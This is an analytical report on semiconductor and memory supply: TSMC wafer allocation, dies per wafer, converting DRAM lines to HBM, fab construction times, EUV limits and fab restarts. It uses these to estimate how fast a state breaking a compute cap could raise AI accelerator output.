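These numbers are rough. 김 gives a total of 250,000 wafers for the end of 2026, but the separate estimates in the same report add up to 280,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 5-nanometre-family shipments in the last quarter of 2024 works out at about 150,000 wafers a month. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). The 2- and 3-nanometre families probably made up no more than a sixth of those wafers, but they brought in 41 percent of wafer revenue.

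TSMC reports its revenue by process and by market, but its high-performance computing (HPC) category is much wider than AI. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* lists PC processors, game console chips and data-centre processors in that category alongside accelerators.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | HPC | Phones | 5 nm | 3 nm | 2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 33.1 | 57% | 30% | 37% | 23% | none |
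| Q4 2025 | 33.7 | 55% | 32% | 35% | 28% | none |
| Q1 2026 | 35.9 | 61% | 26% | 36% | 25% | none |
| Q2 2026 | 40.2 | 66% | 22% | 33% | 30% | 3% |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 68% | 21% | 28% | 33% | 8% |

The market columns show shares of total revenue, and the process columns show shares of wafer revenue. The year-earlier figures come from TSMC (2025) and *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. The latest figures come from Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026).

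In 2025, HPC made up 58 percent of TSMC's revenue. AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of revenue, or about a third of HPC. The rest of HPC brought in roughly 40 percent of the total, more than phones at 29 percent. A state could also take wafers from PC and console chips, but it would have to be more careful with data-centre processors and network chips, because every AI server needs them. Wei says AI agents are increasing demand for ordinary data-centre processors, and that TSMC is working with customers to balance wafers between processors and accelerators.

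Phone chips probably use around 100,000 leading-edge wafers a month. TSMC's revenue from them was $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If two-thirds of that came from leading-edge wafers, and each wafer sold for the common trade estimate of about $20,000, phone chips used about 110,000 a month. The true figure could easily be a third higher or lower.

### What 10,000 wafers a month would yield

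The number of accelerators in a wafer depends on the size of the die and the density of defects. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres, and S is the die's area in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the partial dies lost around the edge. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so the formula gives 86.8 minus 23.4, or 63 whole dies.

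Some of these dies will contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area S without a defect is e^(−S×D). TSMC does not disclose D, but 0.1 defects per square centimetre is a reasonable assumption for a well-established process. At that density, 44 percent of H100 dies would have no defects. Nvidia can sell many of the others because the H100 uses only 132 of the 144 processor blocks in the full design, so a defect in a spare block does no harm. If defects are harmless in half of the die's area, the yield rises to 67 percent, or about 42 good dies per wafer.

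A phone processor of 100 square millimetres fits on a wafer about 640 times, and defects ruin far fewer of them.

| Defects per square centimetre | Good H100 dies per wafer | Good phone chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51 | 609 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 579 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 524 |

Doubling the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the number of working accelerators per wafer by a third, but the number of working phone chips by only a tenth. This is one reason phone makers are often the first to use a new process. Money.bg expects Apple to be the main customer for the 2-nanometre process, which it would use for the iPhone 18 Pro's processor. A government that seized 2-nanometre lines in their first year would therefore get fewer accelerators per wafer than from an older process.

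Moving 10,000 wafer starts a month from phones to accelerators would supply 120,000 wafers a year. At 42 good dies each, that is about 5 million H100s, close to the 5.3 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the industry sold in 2024. Phone makers would lose nearly 70 million processors a year, enough for about one in 17 phones sold in a normal year. The 10,000 wafers a month are about 7 percent of the 5-nanometre family's estimated output.

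The same wafers could make B200s instead. The table assumes that each of the B200's two dies is as large as the H100's die, and that a CoWoS wafer holds 30 H100-size packages or 15 B200-size ones, counts close to trade estimates.

| Yearly result of 10,000 wafer starts a month | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 5.0 million | 2.5 million |
| H100-equivalents | 5.0 million | 6.3 million |
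| HBM needed | 400 million gigabytes | 480 million gigabytes |
| CoWoS wafers needed per month | 14,000 | 14,000 |

TSMC would need about a fifth of the CoWoS packaging capacity it had at the end of 2025. Because packaging is already in short supply, that capacity would have to come from other accelerators.

Memory would stop the gain sooner. The industry sold roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which needed between 1.0 and 1.5 billion gigabytes of HBM, assuming the B200's and B300's ratios of memory to computing power. The extra 5 million H100s would need another 400 million gigabytes. The four leading designers already used 97 percent of the world's HBM by the end of 2025. The remaining 3 percent would supply only about half a million H100s, a tenth of the number the wafers could provide, and the other dies would go into storage.

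Freed wafers become more useful if designers also go back to accelerators with less memory. The HBM in 1.7 million B300s would be enough for 2.5 million B200s. The 840,000 additional accelerators would need only about 3,300 logic wafers a month and would add 2.1 million H100-equivalents a year, if packaging lines could handle them. Cerebras's WSE-3 avoids the HBM limit because it uses none. Cerebras makes it on a 5-nanometre process, one per wafer, so 10,000 wafers a month could yield up to 120,000 processors a year, minus any that fail.

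Wafer supply would rarely limit a state that could command the fabs. Switching every leading-edge phone wafer to accelerators would yield more than 50 million H100 dies a year. But packaging those dies would require about twice TSMC's end-of-2025 CoWoS capacity, and their memory would require three or four times 2025's HBM output.

The first year's gain would also be smaller than the annual rate, because wafers started on the day of the decision would take five or six months to become finished accelerators. That would leave about half a year of output, or 2.5 million H100s. The delay would give other states a short warning, but only if they noticed the change in wafer starts.

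### The squeeze of 2025 and 2026

TSMC's customers have been competing for these lines since 2025, and so far the company has directed its growth to AI without taking much capacity from phones. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, HPC revenue rose from about $18.9 billion to $31.8 billion, while phone revenue slipped from $9.9 billion to $9.8 billion. Phones' share of revenue fell by nine percentage points because the rest of the business grew.

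Phone makers probably received somewhat fewer wafers for their money, because Money.bg reports that analysts expected price increases of up to 15 percent, and phone chips were moving to more expensive processes. Rising memory costs also weakened sales of cheaper phones and PCs, which reduced demand for wafers. But phone revenue rose 10 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, when phone makers usually stock up for new models, so phone companies could still buy more at the tightest point of the shortage.

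In July, an analyst suggested to Wei that demand for processes of 3 nanometres and below exceeded supply by 30 to 50 percent. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". He was also sceptical of customers' forecasts, and suggested that they could not all be right. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the racks, to make sure that its chips will not sit in storage. Such caution slows a commercial shift to accelerators, but a government that was stockpiling chips could ignore it.

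TSMC responded mainly by expanding capacity for its 3-nanometre family, although Wei said in April that the company historically does not add capacity to a process once it has reached its target. It is building new 3-nanometre fabs and converting 5-nanometre lines. It is also closing two old fabs that use 150- and 200-millimetre wafers, and will use the space to support leading-edge production.

The press estimates imply that 3-nanometre capacity would grow by 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month during 2026, before any of the new 3-nanometre fabs opens. That is the best available evidence of how much a firm can add in one year within its existing buildings. 김's sources said that converting 5-nanometre lines would let capacity reach 180,000 wafers a month two or three months sooner, so conversion accounts for only part of the expansion.

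Converting 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre also loses some output. Trade estimates put a 5-nanometre wafer at about 14 EUV exposures and a wafer of the main 3-nanometre processes at about 20. If EUV machines are the bottleneck, those that supported 10,000 5-nanometre wafers can support only 7,000 3-nanometre wafers. At that rate, producing the whole increase in 3-nanometre output through conversion would have taken about 80,000 5-nanometre wafers a month, half of the 5-nanometre family's estimated output. Yet that family's revenue stayed near $13 billion a quarter through the first nine months of 2026. New tools in existing cleanrooms and higher productivity probably accounted for much of the increase, though higher prices may hide part of the decline in 5-nanometre output.

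Another drawback of converting 5-nanometre lines to make newer chips during a surge is that it removes capacity for the H100 and Blackwell chips, whose designs and yields are well understood. A state in a hurry might do better to leave the lines as they are and change only which chips they make.

### How long a new fab takes

Building a new fab is the slower way to get more wafers. Wei's estimate of three to five years broadly fits TSMC's recent record, though the time varies widely between countries. The table combines the start dates that TSMC announced at the time with production dates from its 2026 briefings and from UDN.

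| Fab | Construction began | Volume production | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan, first 5-nanometre phase | January 2018 | 2020 | a little over 2 years |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab (mature nodes) | 2022 | late 2024 | about 2½ years |
| Arizona, first fab | 2021 | late 2024 | about 3½ years |
| Arizona, second fab | late 2022 | planned for Q3 2027 | nearly 5 years |
| Arizona, third fab | 2025 | 2028 at the earliest | about 3 years or more |
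| Kumamoto, second fab (3-nanometre) | 2025 | planned for 2028 | 2½ to 3 years |

Taiwan is fastest because TSMC's engineers, suppliers and spare parts are nearby, and because TSMC builds new phases there on sites that already have power, water and trained staff. The second Arizona fab was slow partly because TSMC chose to postpone it from its original 2026 target, before bringing it forward again when AI demand rose. Arizona's third fab may be quicker if TSMC has learned from the first two, as Wei says it has.

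TSMC now has nearly 20 fabs under construction, 13 of them in Taiwan, counting both wafer and packaging plants. In July it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei expected this to pay for four or more additional fabs but gave no dates. Most of the new capacity already under way will arrive in 2027 and 2028, so if a cap collapsed in those years, the industry would be much larger than it is today, and a considerable part of it could be shells without tools.

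### EUV machines

New fabs also need EUV machines from ASML, which sells only about fifty a year (it booked revenue for 53 in 2023 and 44 in 2024). How many wafers a machine can support depends on how many EUV exposures each wafer needs. If a machine makes 1,500 exposures a day and each wafer needs 20, it supports 2,250 wafers a month. At that rate, adding 10,000 wafers a month would take four or five machines, and ASML's entire yearly output would support about 110,000 wafers a month.

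김's sources expect TSMC's combined 2- and 3-nanometre capacity to rise by about 150,000 wafers a month between the end of 2026 and 2028. On the same assumptions, that would take 67 EUV machines, about two-thirds of what ASML would make in two years at its recent rate. Samsung, Intel and the memory makers also want EUV machines. TSMC says it foresees no equipment bottleneck because it plans with its suppliers far in advance, but an actor that began ordering after a cap collapsed would not have that advantage. TSMC could buy fewer new machines by reusing some from its 5-nanometre lines.

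ASML can expand production, but slowly. An analyst on TSMC's July 2026 call noted that ASML had announced the day before that it would increase EUV capacity for 2028. ASML's newest machines, high-NA EUV, print finer features but expose only half the usual area at once. An accelerator die the size of the H100's would not fit in one exposure, so manufacturers would have to join two exposures precisely or divide the design into smaller dies. Wei says TSMC is working with ASML to make the machines cheaper and more mature before it decides whether to use them.

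## Turning ordinary memory lines over to high-bandwidth memory

A state that diverted phone wafers to accelerators would soon run short of HBM. The fastest way to make more is to convert lines that make ordinary DRAM for phones, PCs and servers. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have been doing this since the AI boom began, so we can use their record to judge how quickly lines can be converted and how this affects other memory buyers.

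### What a DRAM line can reuse

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor, and the array of capacitors is much the same in a phone, a server and an HBM stack. According to Computer Weekly's *Chip makers warn of a looming shortage in DRAM and SSD*, manufacturers etch HBM and DDR5 on the same production lines, and the two differ in how they connect to the processor. A DDR5 module exchanges data over 64 wires and an HBM4 stack over 2,048, so every die in the stack needs room for densely packed vertical copper connections.

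| Step | Can an ordinary DRAM line do it? |
|---|---|
| Transistors, capacitors and wiring | Yes, with new masks and recipes |
| Holes through the silicon, filled with copper | Only with extra etching and plating tools |
| Thinning the wafer and adding bumps to its back | Only with extra tools |
| Stacking 8 or 12 dies and testing the stack | No, this needs a separate assembly line |
| The base die under the stack | No for HBM4, unless the firm can make logic chips |

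Most of the expensive equipment in a memory fab therefore stays where it is. But HBM needs recent DRAM processes, so a plant that still makes DDR4 would have to upgrade its tools first.

Stacking is the harder part to expand. *Samsung вложит $34 млрд в производство памяти HBM* ("Samsung will invest $34 billion in HBM production," 2026) describes packaging as one of the limits on HBM output, since one bad connection can ruin a whole stack. If each added die bonds correctly with probability p, a stack of n dies works with probability pⁿ, so taller stacks fail more often. At 99 percent per die, 92 percent of 8-high stacks and 89 percent of 12-high stacks work. At 98 percent, the shares fall to 85 and 78 percent. A newly trained crew that did one percentage point worse on each die would therefore lose about another tenth of its 12-high stacks, along with the good dies inside them.

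HBM4, which entered volume production in 2026, also depends on logic fabs. Its base die connects the memory stack to the accelerator, and memory makers used to produce it on their own DRAM processes. SK hynix now has TSMC make its HBM4 base dies on a 12-nanometre process, while Samsung uses its own 4-nanometre lines, according to Asianet Newsable's *Samsung Reportedly Ramps 4nm Capacity For Memory Chips*. Micron still makes its own base dies. Wang (2026), in *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4*, puts the share of Samsung's 4-nanometre capacity used for base dies in August at 50 to 60 percent.

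A 12-high stack needs twelve memory dies and one base die of roughly the same size, so about one base-die wafer is needed for every twelve memory wafers. That is a small number, but other customers want the same production lines, and Samsung has raised its prices for new 4-nanometre orders. A state that wanted to move quickly could avoid the problem by going back to HBM3E, the previous generation.

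### The wafer trade

The trade ratio is the wafer capacity needed to make a given number of HBM bits, divided by the capacity needed to make the same number of DDR5 bits. It exceeds one because HBM has larger dies and lower yields. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra put it at three to one and said it rises with every generation of HBM. By June 2026, Micron's operations chief put it at more than three, according to S&P Global (2026). Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, gives a range of three to four.

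These claims come mostly from companies that sell memory, but a TrendForce forecast allows a check. TrendForce expects HBM to take about 30 percent of DRAM wafers at the end of 2027 and to supply about 13 percent of the bits, according to 金融界's *三星高管预计HBM明年将占DRAM全球产能近三成* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. HBM would then yield 13/30, or 0.43, units of memory per unit of wafers, while other DRAM would yield 87/70, or 1.24, about 2.9 times as much.

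TrendForce's older figures on die size and yield imply a ratio of only 1.7 to 2.1. The gap may arise partly because newer HBM has larger dies and partly because HBM is being compared with DDR5 made on a more advanced process. The ratio will probably keep rising. According to the Russian site CNews, Samsung's Jaejoong Kim said in October 2026 that the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, will have larger dies and considerably more metal layers. Extra layers also occupy tools for longer, so a fab can finish fewer wafers.

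Each HBM wafer replaces one ordinary wafer, not three, but supplies about a third as many bits. If HBM has a share h of all DRAM wafers and a government moves another 10 percent of the total to it, HBM output rises by a fraction 0.1/h and ordinary DRAM output falls by a fraction 0.1/(1 − h), assuming yields stay the same.

| HBM's starting share of wafers | HBM output | Ordinary DRAM output | All DRAM bits, ratio of 3 | All DRAM bits, ratio of 4 |
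|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +50% | −13% | −8% | −9% |
| 23% | +43% | −13% | −8% | −9% |
| 30% | +33% | −14% | −8% | −10% |

The trade ratio hardly matters to a state that only wants accelerators, since it changes how much ordinary memory other users lose but not the percentage gain in HBM. HBM's starting share of wafers matters more, because the same diversion that raises HBM output by half today would raise it by only a third once HBM takes 30 percent of wafers.

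At a ratio of three to one, the 288 gigabytes of HBM in one Nvidia B300 displace 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Micron found that amount in 59 percent of flagship phones in late 2025.

### The conversion from 2024 to 2026

HBM's share of DRAM wafers reached 20 to 23 percent in 2026. The lower figure comes from a Samsung vice president in CNA's *Samsung Electronics says HBM to account for nearly 30% of industry DRAM*, and the higher one comes from TrendForce in IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行*. Both expect the share to be nearly 30 percent in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Samsung to Triple DRAM Capital Expenditure Amid Rising AI Demand* already puts it at 32 percent in December 2026, perhaps because that estimate counts capacity that makers have reserved for the next year.

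Memory makers do not publish their HBM wafer starts, and an outside estimate is available only for Samsung. *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%* (卜) cites the estimate from the Seoul Economic Daily. It is in wafers, not finished stacks.

| | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | 33% | 50% | 18% |
| HBM wafers per month, 2026 | about 180,000 | not available | not available |
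| HBM wafers per month, 2027 | about 250,000 | not available | not available |
| Forecast growth in all DRAM wafers, 2027 | 1.3% | 11.9% | 8.3% |

The last row, from the brokerage IBK, implies that most of Samsung's extra HBM will come from wafers now used for ordinary memory. Trade estimates put Samsung's total DRAM output at roughly 650,000 wafers a month, so growth of 1.3 percent adds only 8,000 or 9,000, while HBM would take 70,000 more. Samsung would therefore have to withdraw about 60,000 wafers a month from ordinary memory, around an eighth of the wafers it now uses there. Its total bit output can still grow by more than 20 percent, because newer processes fit more bits on each wafer.

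SK hynix has relied more on new space. It opened its M15X fab in Cheongju early in October 2025, after two years of construction, and began moving in tools for HBM production the following year, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*. Micron said in December 2025 that it was bringing forward equipment orders and speeding up installation, mainly for HBM.

The two Korean firms have also converted factories for NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives. In November 2025 Samsung said it would favour DRAM over NAND at its Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong sites, and Computer Weekly reports that Samsung and SK hynix were dismantling NAND lines to install DRAM ones. Converting a NAND line to DRAM is a much bigger job than moving a DRAM line to HBM, because NAND needs a different mix of tools, but the companies keep the cleanroom and its power supply, air handling and staff.

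New processes held back the early results. At the time, only 50 to 70 percent of the DRAM chips made on Samsung's newest process worked, compared with the usual 80 percent, so each wafer produced an eighth to three-eighths fewer working chips. Samsung uses that process for the memory dies in its HBM4, and a state that converted lines in a rush could expect similar losses for several months.

Deliveries can rise much faster than capacity once a product is ready. Samsung's HBM sales volume grew by more than 80 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Financial News' *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics Completes Development of HBM4 and Ships Samples* (2025). In August 2026 Samsung expected HBM4 sales to triple in a quarter while its total DRAM bits grew by only a few percent, according to another S&P Global note (2026). Given HBM's long production cycle, Samsung must have started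 those wafers at least half a year earlier. Customers were still testing the new memory then, and sales jumped when they approved it.

Experience can also help manufacturers raise output faster. Micron began shipping HBM4 in March 2026 and increased output about twice as fast as it had for its 12-high HBM3E, with better yields than planned.

Memory makers have not always had a profit incentive to convert lines to HBM. The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* reports TrendForce's finding that a wafer of server DDR5 earned more than a wafer of HBM in the first quarter of 2026, because long contracts kept HBM prices from rising as fast as other memory prices. The pace of conversion in 2026 may therefore understate how fast the industry could convert if ordered to.

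### What other users lost

The shift has hurt phone and PC makers most. Samsung's analysts expect worldwide phone shipments to fall by more than 10 percent, or roughly 120 million phones, in 2026. Part of that decline comes from memory makers moving ordinary DRAM from phones to servers, rather than from HBM. TrendForce estimates that HBM and standard server modules together take 51 percent of all DRAM bits in 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：記憶體合約價續升 估明年占主要 CSP 資本支出比重68%*.

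Micron's unit for phones and PCs was its only one to ship less memory in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Micron also closed Crucial, the brand under which it sold memory to the public. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports that some computer makers have started shipping machines with lower specifications.

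The NAND conversions spread the shortage to storage. Phison, which makes controllers for solid-state drives, had sold all of its 2026 output by November 2025. Lenovo stockpiled parts, and Acer reportedly sent a delegation to buy directly from Samsung's factories.

A government could defend such losses more easily than a shortage of food or fuel, at least for a year or two, because people can keep using their old phones. It would have to spare server memory from the cuts, because AI servers need ordinary DRAM too.

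### Why new plants arrive slowly

Conversion uses up cleanroom space, which is in fixed supply, and memory makers are short of it. Building a fab used to take about 18 months and now takes more than three years, according to the brokerage KB Securities, and equipment deliveries add more delay. Bank of America's research arm expects Samsung to spend $89.4 billion on DRAM plants and equipment in 2025–27, almost three times as much as in 2020–22. Much of that spending is for buildings, utilities and stacking tools, which helps explain why wafer output barely grows.

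| Plant | Purpose | Progress and expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | DRAM for HBM | Opened October 2025, HBM output from 2026 |
| Micron, Singapore | HBM packaging | Meaningful supply in 2027 |
| Micron, Idaho, first fab | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Idaho, second fab | DRAM | Construction from 2026, running by end of 2028 |
| Samsung, Onyang | HBM packaging | Begun November 2026, line starts June 2028 |
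| Samsung, Taylor, second fab | HBM base dies | Construction from November 2026, production in 2030 |
| Micron, New York, first fab | DRAM | Supply from 2030 |

Micron gave these dates in December 2025. TradingPedia's *Samsung 2nd Texas Fab Tapped for AMD, Nvidia HBM Supply* (2026) reports the plan for Taylor, citing the Maeil Business Newspaper, and Samsung declined to comment on it. SK hynix also broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in August 2026.

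Onyang is the most relevant project for a surge because it shows how long a new stacking plant takes even when a company hurries. Samsung moved the project forward by about a year and still needs 19 months to start the first line. Korean press reports put mass production in May 2029, two and a half years after the groundbreaking, though Samsung has not confirmed that date. About 40 trillion won of the planned 46 trillion will pay for equipment, which Samsung will install in stages.

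Smaller firms will not fill the gap soon. Taiwan's Nanya plans to start 30,000 wafers a month at a new plant in 2028, and Winbond, also Taiwanese, expects mass production at an expanded plant at the end of 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *三星示警…DRAM明年更吃緊 有助南亞科、華邦接單量能*. Both concentrate on ordinary DRAM, so their output would replace some of what the large firms withdraw, which could make a later conversion less disruptive.

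The large makers all expect the shortage to last. Samsung says it will worsen in 2027 and continue in 2028. Micron expects its 2027 and 2028 financial years to be much tighter than 2026, according to 鲍's *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*. The extra construction money Micron announced in September 2026 will mostly pay for cleanrooms that open in late 2028 or later, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 and blames difficult processes and long construction times, in results quoted by TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'*.

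These firms benefit when customers expect a lasting shortage, because those customers are more willing to sign long contracts. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity grows, and sees a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang 2026, *Sigmaintell*). If the makers are right, a state that broke a compute cap before 2030 would find every memory line busy and would have to take wafers from other customers, whereas it might find idle lines if Sigmaintell is right.

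### How much HBM a forced conversion could add

Suppose a government controls the memory plants and orders them to make as much HBM as possible, regardless of cost. South Korea is the obvious case, because Samsung and SK hynix earned 83 percent of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

The supply of DRAM wafers would not be the first limit on HBM output. If HBM takes 23 percent of DRAM wafers and needs three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, it supplies about 9 percent of the bits. Server modules take about 42 percent of the bits, and phones, PCs, cars and everything else take the remaining 49 percent. Those other uses occupy roughly 40 percent of all DRAM wafers. Converting all of those wafers to HBM would raise its output to about 2.8 times the starting level without reducing the supply of server modules. The practical ceiling is lower, because some of those wafers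 come from older lines that cannot make HBM.

Production time and stacking capacity limit how fast HBM output can rise. The ranges below are estimates of how far monthly output would rise above its level on the day of the order, assuming foreign suppliers keep delivering. The first column applies to an industry that is already expanding, as it was in late 2026, and the second to one where a cap has stopped new equipment orders and the existing stacking lines are full.

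| Time after the order | Already expanding | Equipment orders frozen beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| 12 months | 30–60% | 10–30% |
| 24 months | 80–150% | 50–120% |

HBM output can barely rise in the first six months, because a wafer started after the order is still in production when that period ends. Half-made DDR5 wafers cannot become HBM. The government could gain a few percent by moving HBM wafers to the front of the queues and releasing stacks that customers had not finished testing.

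By twelve months, the converted lines have been producing wafers for several months at reduced yields, and all of those wafers have to pass through stacking lines that were installed or already purchased at the start. The gain in the first column would come mostly from expansion that was under way before the order, such as Samsung's plan for 39 percent more HBM wafers in 2027. The second column depends on running the old stacking lines harder and fixing their worst bottlenecks.

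The second year's gains depend on new stacking equipment. If it takes as long to arrive and install as packaging tools for CoWoS did in 2026, a line the government ordered on the first day would start work after nine to twelve months and deliver its first stacks a month or two later. Some of these lines could go in former NAND space, so the government would not have to wait for a plant like Onyang. The 24-month ranges are wide mostly because it is uncertain how many bonding machines manufacturers could supply and how quickly new crews would learn to use them.

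The total extra HBM is less than the final rates would yield over the whole period. If output rises evenly between the dates in the table, the extra HBM over the first year equals one to two and a half months of production at the starting rate, or less than two months if a cap had frozen the industry's orders. Over two years, it equals seven to fifteen months in the first case and four to ten with frozen orders.

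Putting less memory in each accelerator would stretch the supply sooner. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* reports that chip designers are already considering 8-high stacks instead of 12-high ones for 2027. An 8-high stack holds a third less memory, so a complete switch would let the same supply of memory dies equip 50 percent more accelerators. Stacking lines could make the change within weeks if the 8-high version were already in production. Building that many accelerators would also take 50 percent more base dies, logic dies and packaging slots.

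A shift towards customised memory would make it harder for a government to pool all available HBM. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, says AI memory is moving from standard products to partly or fully customised ones, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of 2030*. A stack with a base die designed for one company's accelerator may not work in another's, so one designer could have unused stacks while another runs short.

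If foreign toolmakers stopped deliveries on the day of the order, the government would still have plenty of DRAM wafers, but it could not raise the output of its stacking lines much beyond what repairs and longer shifts allow. Output would probably level off at 10 to 30 percent above its starting level, and could fall later as spare parts ran out.

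## Restarting factories that have stood idle

Production of wafers, memory and packaging can surge fastest when the factories are already running. A compute cap that lasted for years might leave some of them half used, switched off or empty. No advanced fab is known to have restarted after years under a legal cap. The closest cases are accidents that stopped fabs for days or months, production cuts that memory makers made for commercial reasons, and an Intel building in Arizona that stood without tools for more than three years.

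### Accidental stoppages

Fabs run day and night, and their tools need clean air and a steady temperature. NXP, a Dutch maker of car and industrial chips, keeps its clean rooms within about one degree of their target temperature. If power, gas or water fails for even a fraction of a second, its engineers have to recheck equipment and wafers. A planned maintenance stop at NXP takes about a week, and the restart takes two more weeks.

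In February 2021, a winter storm hit Texas, and Austin's power company asked chipmakers to shut down so that homes could have the electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Has Troubles Restarting Texas Fab*. NXP evacuated all but about 20 people from each of its two fabs there. Backup generators kept the tanks of chemicals and gases safe, but the cold burst copper pipes in the air-handling units. Workers later cut through the roof and lowered replacements in by crane.

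To restart its fabs, NXP first restored the safety systems and tested the air, then powered up just under 1,000 tools in each fab and measured the dust particles on every one before using it on product wafers. The company resumed initial operations 24 days after the shutdown and had by then lost about a month of production, according to NXP (2021).

The table gives the time from each stoppage to recovery for the Austin fabs and the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese maker of car chips. The Infineon date and the later 2011 dates are company forecasts.

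| Stoppage | Production resumes | Full production | Full shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naka, November 2016 earthquake | within 3 days | 3 days | not published |
| Naka, February 2021 earthquake and power cut | 3 days | about 9 days | not published |
| Samsung Austin, 2021 storm | not published | 90% after 6 weeks, 100% within 10 weeks | not published |
| NXP Austin, 2021 storm | 24 days | not published | not published |
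| Infineon Austin, 2021 storm | within 5 weeks | 3½ to 4½ months | not published |
| Naka, March 2021 fire | 29 days | 14 weeks | about 4 months |
| Naka, March 2011 earthquake | 12 weeks | nearly 5 months | more than 6 months |

Recovery time depended mostly on physical damage. Renesas relaunched all its equipment three days after the 2016 earthquake, and SemiMedia's *Renesas' Naka factory resumes full operations* (2021) describes a similar staged restart after the February 2021 one. The fire a month later was far worse. Renesas spent three weeks cleaning the clean room and replacing its air filters, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021), and also had to replace burned tools. The last replacement tools arrived on 27 May, and Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021) puts the building at 88 percent of its old capacity at the end of that month. Full production returned on 24 June, and Renesas' *UPDATE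 10* (2021) forecast normal shipments for the third week of July.

Outside help shortened these recoveries. As many as 1,600 people a day came to Naka after the fire, from equipment makers, materials suppliers and construction firms. After the 2011 earthquake, more than 2,000 workers from other companies helped (Renesas, 2011), and Renesas moved the restart of its larger line up from July to 6 June. A state cut off from foreign toolmakers would have to do without much of this help.

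A restarted fab also has to refill its production line. Renesas began mass production at Naka on 1 June 2011 (Renesas, 2011), and had earlier told customers to expect the first shipments at the end of August. Those three months match the time a wafer spends in a fab. The forecast for full shipments included output from other factories, so Naka alone may have taken longer. Lost production can also be permanent. The German chipmaker Infineon (2021) said it could not make up the wafers its Austin fab had lost because the fab was already running at full capacity.

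These cases probably understate the restart time after a long cap. The fabs had been idle for months at most, their staff were still employed, and their suppliers were still in business. The fabs also make mature-node chips, such as the 14 to 65 nanometre chips that Verdict says Samsung's Austin line produces. A leading-edge fab has more process steps to requalify, as well as EUV machines, which the Austin line does not need. In one respect, the accidents were harder to recover from than a planned shutdown, because nobody had time to drain pipes or protect unfinished wafers. Kim's *Austin Plant Shutdown Damage Estimated at 300 to 400 Billion KRW* reports Samsung's statement that the storm affected about 71,000 wafers.

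### Production cuts in 2022 and 2023

Memory makers cut output when demand for phones and PCs fell in 2022. Kioxia, a Japanese flash memory maker, began that October and cut production by more than 30 percent, according to TrendForce. Micron cut its wafer starts by about 20 percent, and later by nearly 30 percent from their 2022 peak. Samsung followed in April 2023 with its first publicised cut since 1998, according to Asia News Network's *Samsung reduces chip deficit in Q4 on DRAM recovery*.

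Kioxia returned to full production in June 2024, 20 months after its cuts began, but the slump itself took up most of that time. TrendForce's *Kioxia, WD Elevate Capacity Utilization, Pushing NAND Flash Supply Growth to 10.9%* (2024) reports that Kioxia and its partner Western Digital raised their lines to nearly 90 percent of capacity in March 2024, so the last tenth took about three months. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Adjusts DRAM and NAND Flash Capacity to Boost Prices* (2024) cites press reports from early 2024 projecting that the share of Samsung's DRAM capacity in use would rise from 70 percent in the last quarter of 2023 to 81 and then 89 percent in the next two quarters, which would increase output by 27 percent in half a year.

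Samsung was still holding back some products to raise prices, so it could probably have increased output faster. Its lines had never stopped, and the same engineers looked after the idle tools and the working ones beside them. A government in a hurry might refill such a fab in weeks, but finished chips would come out three or four months later, which industry officials told KED Global (2023) is the usual delay.

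Idle tools may not stay available, though. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) reports that the company moved some unused equipment to newer processes. Because those processes need more steps per wafer, Micron expected its wafer starts to remain well below 2022 levels for the foreseeable future, and it warned that adding capacity back would take a long time. Three months later, its *Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) cited reports that other memory makers were doing the same.

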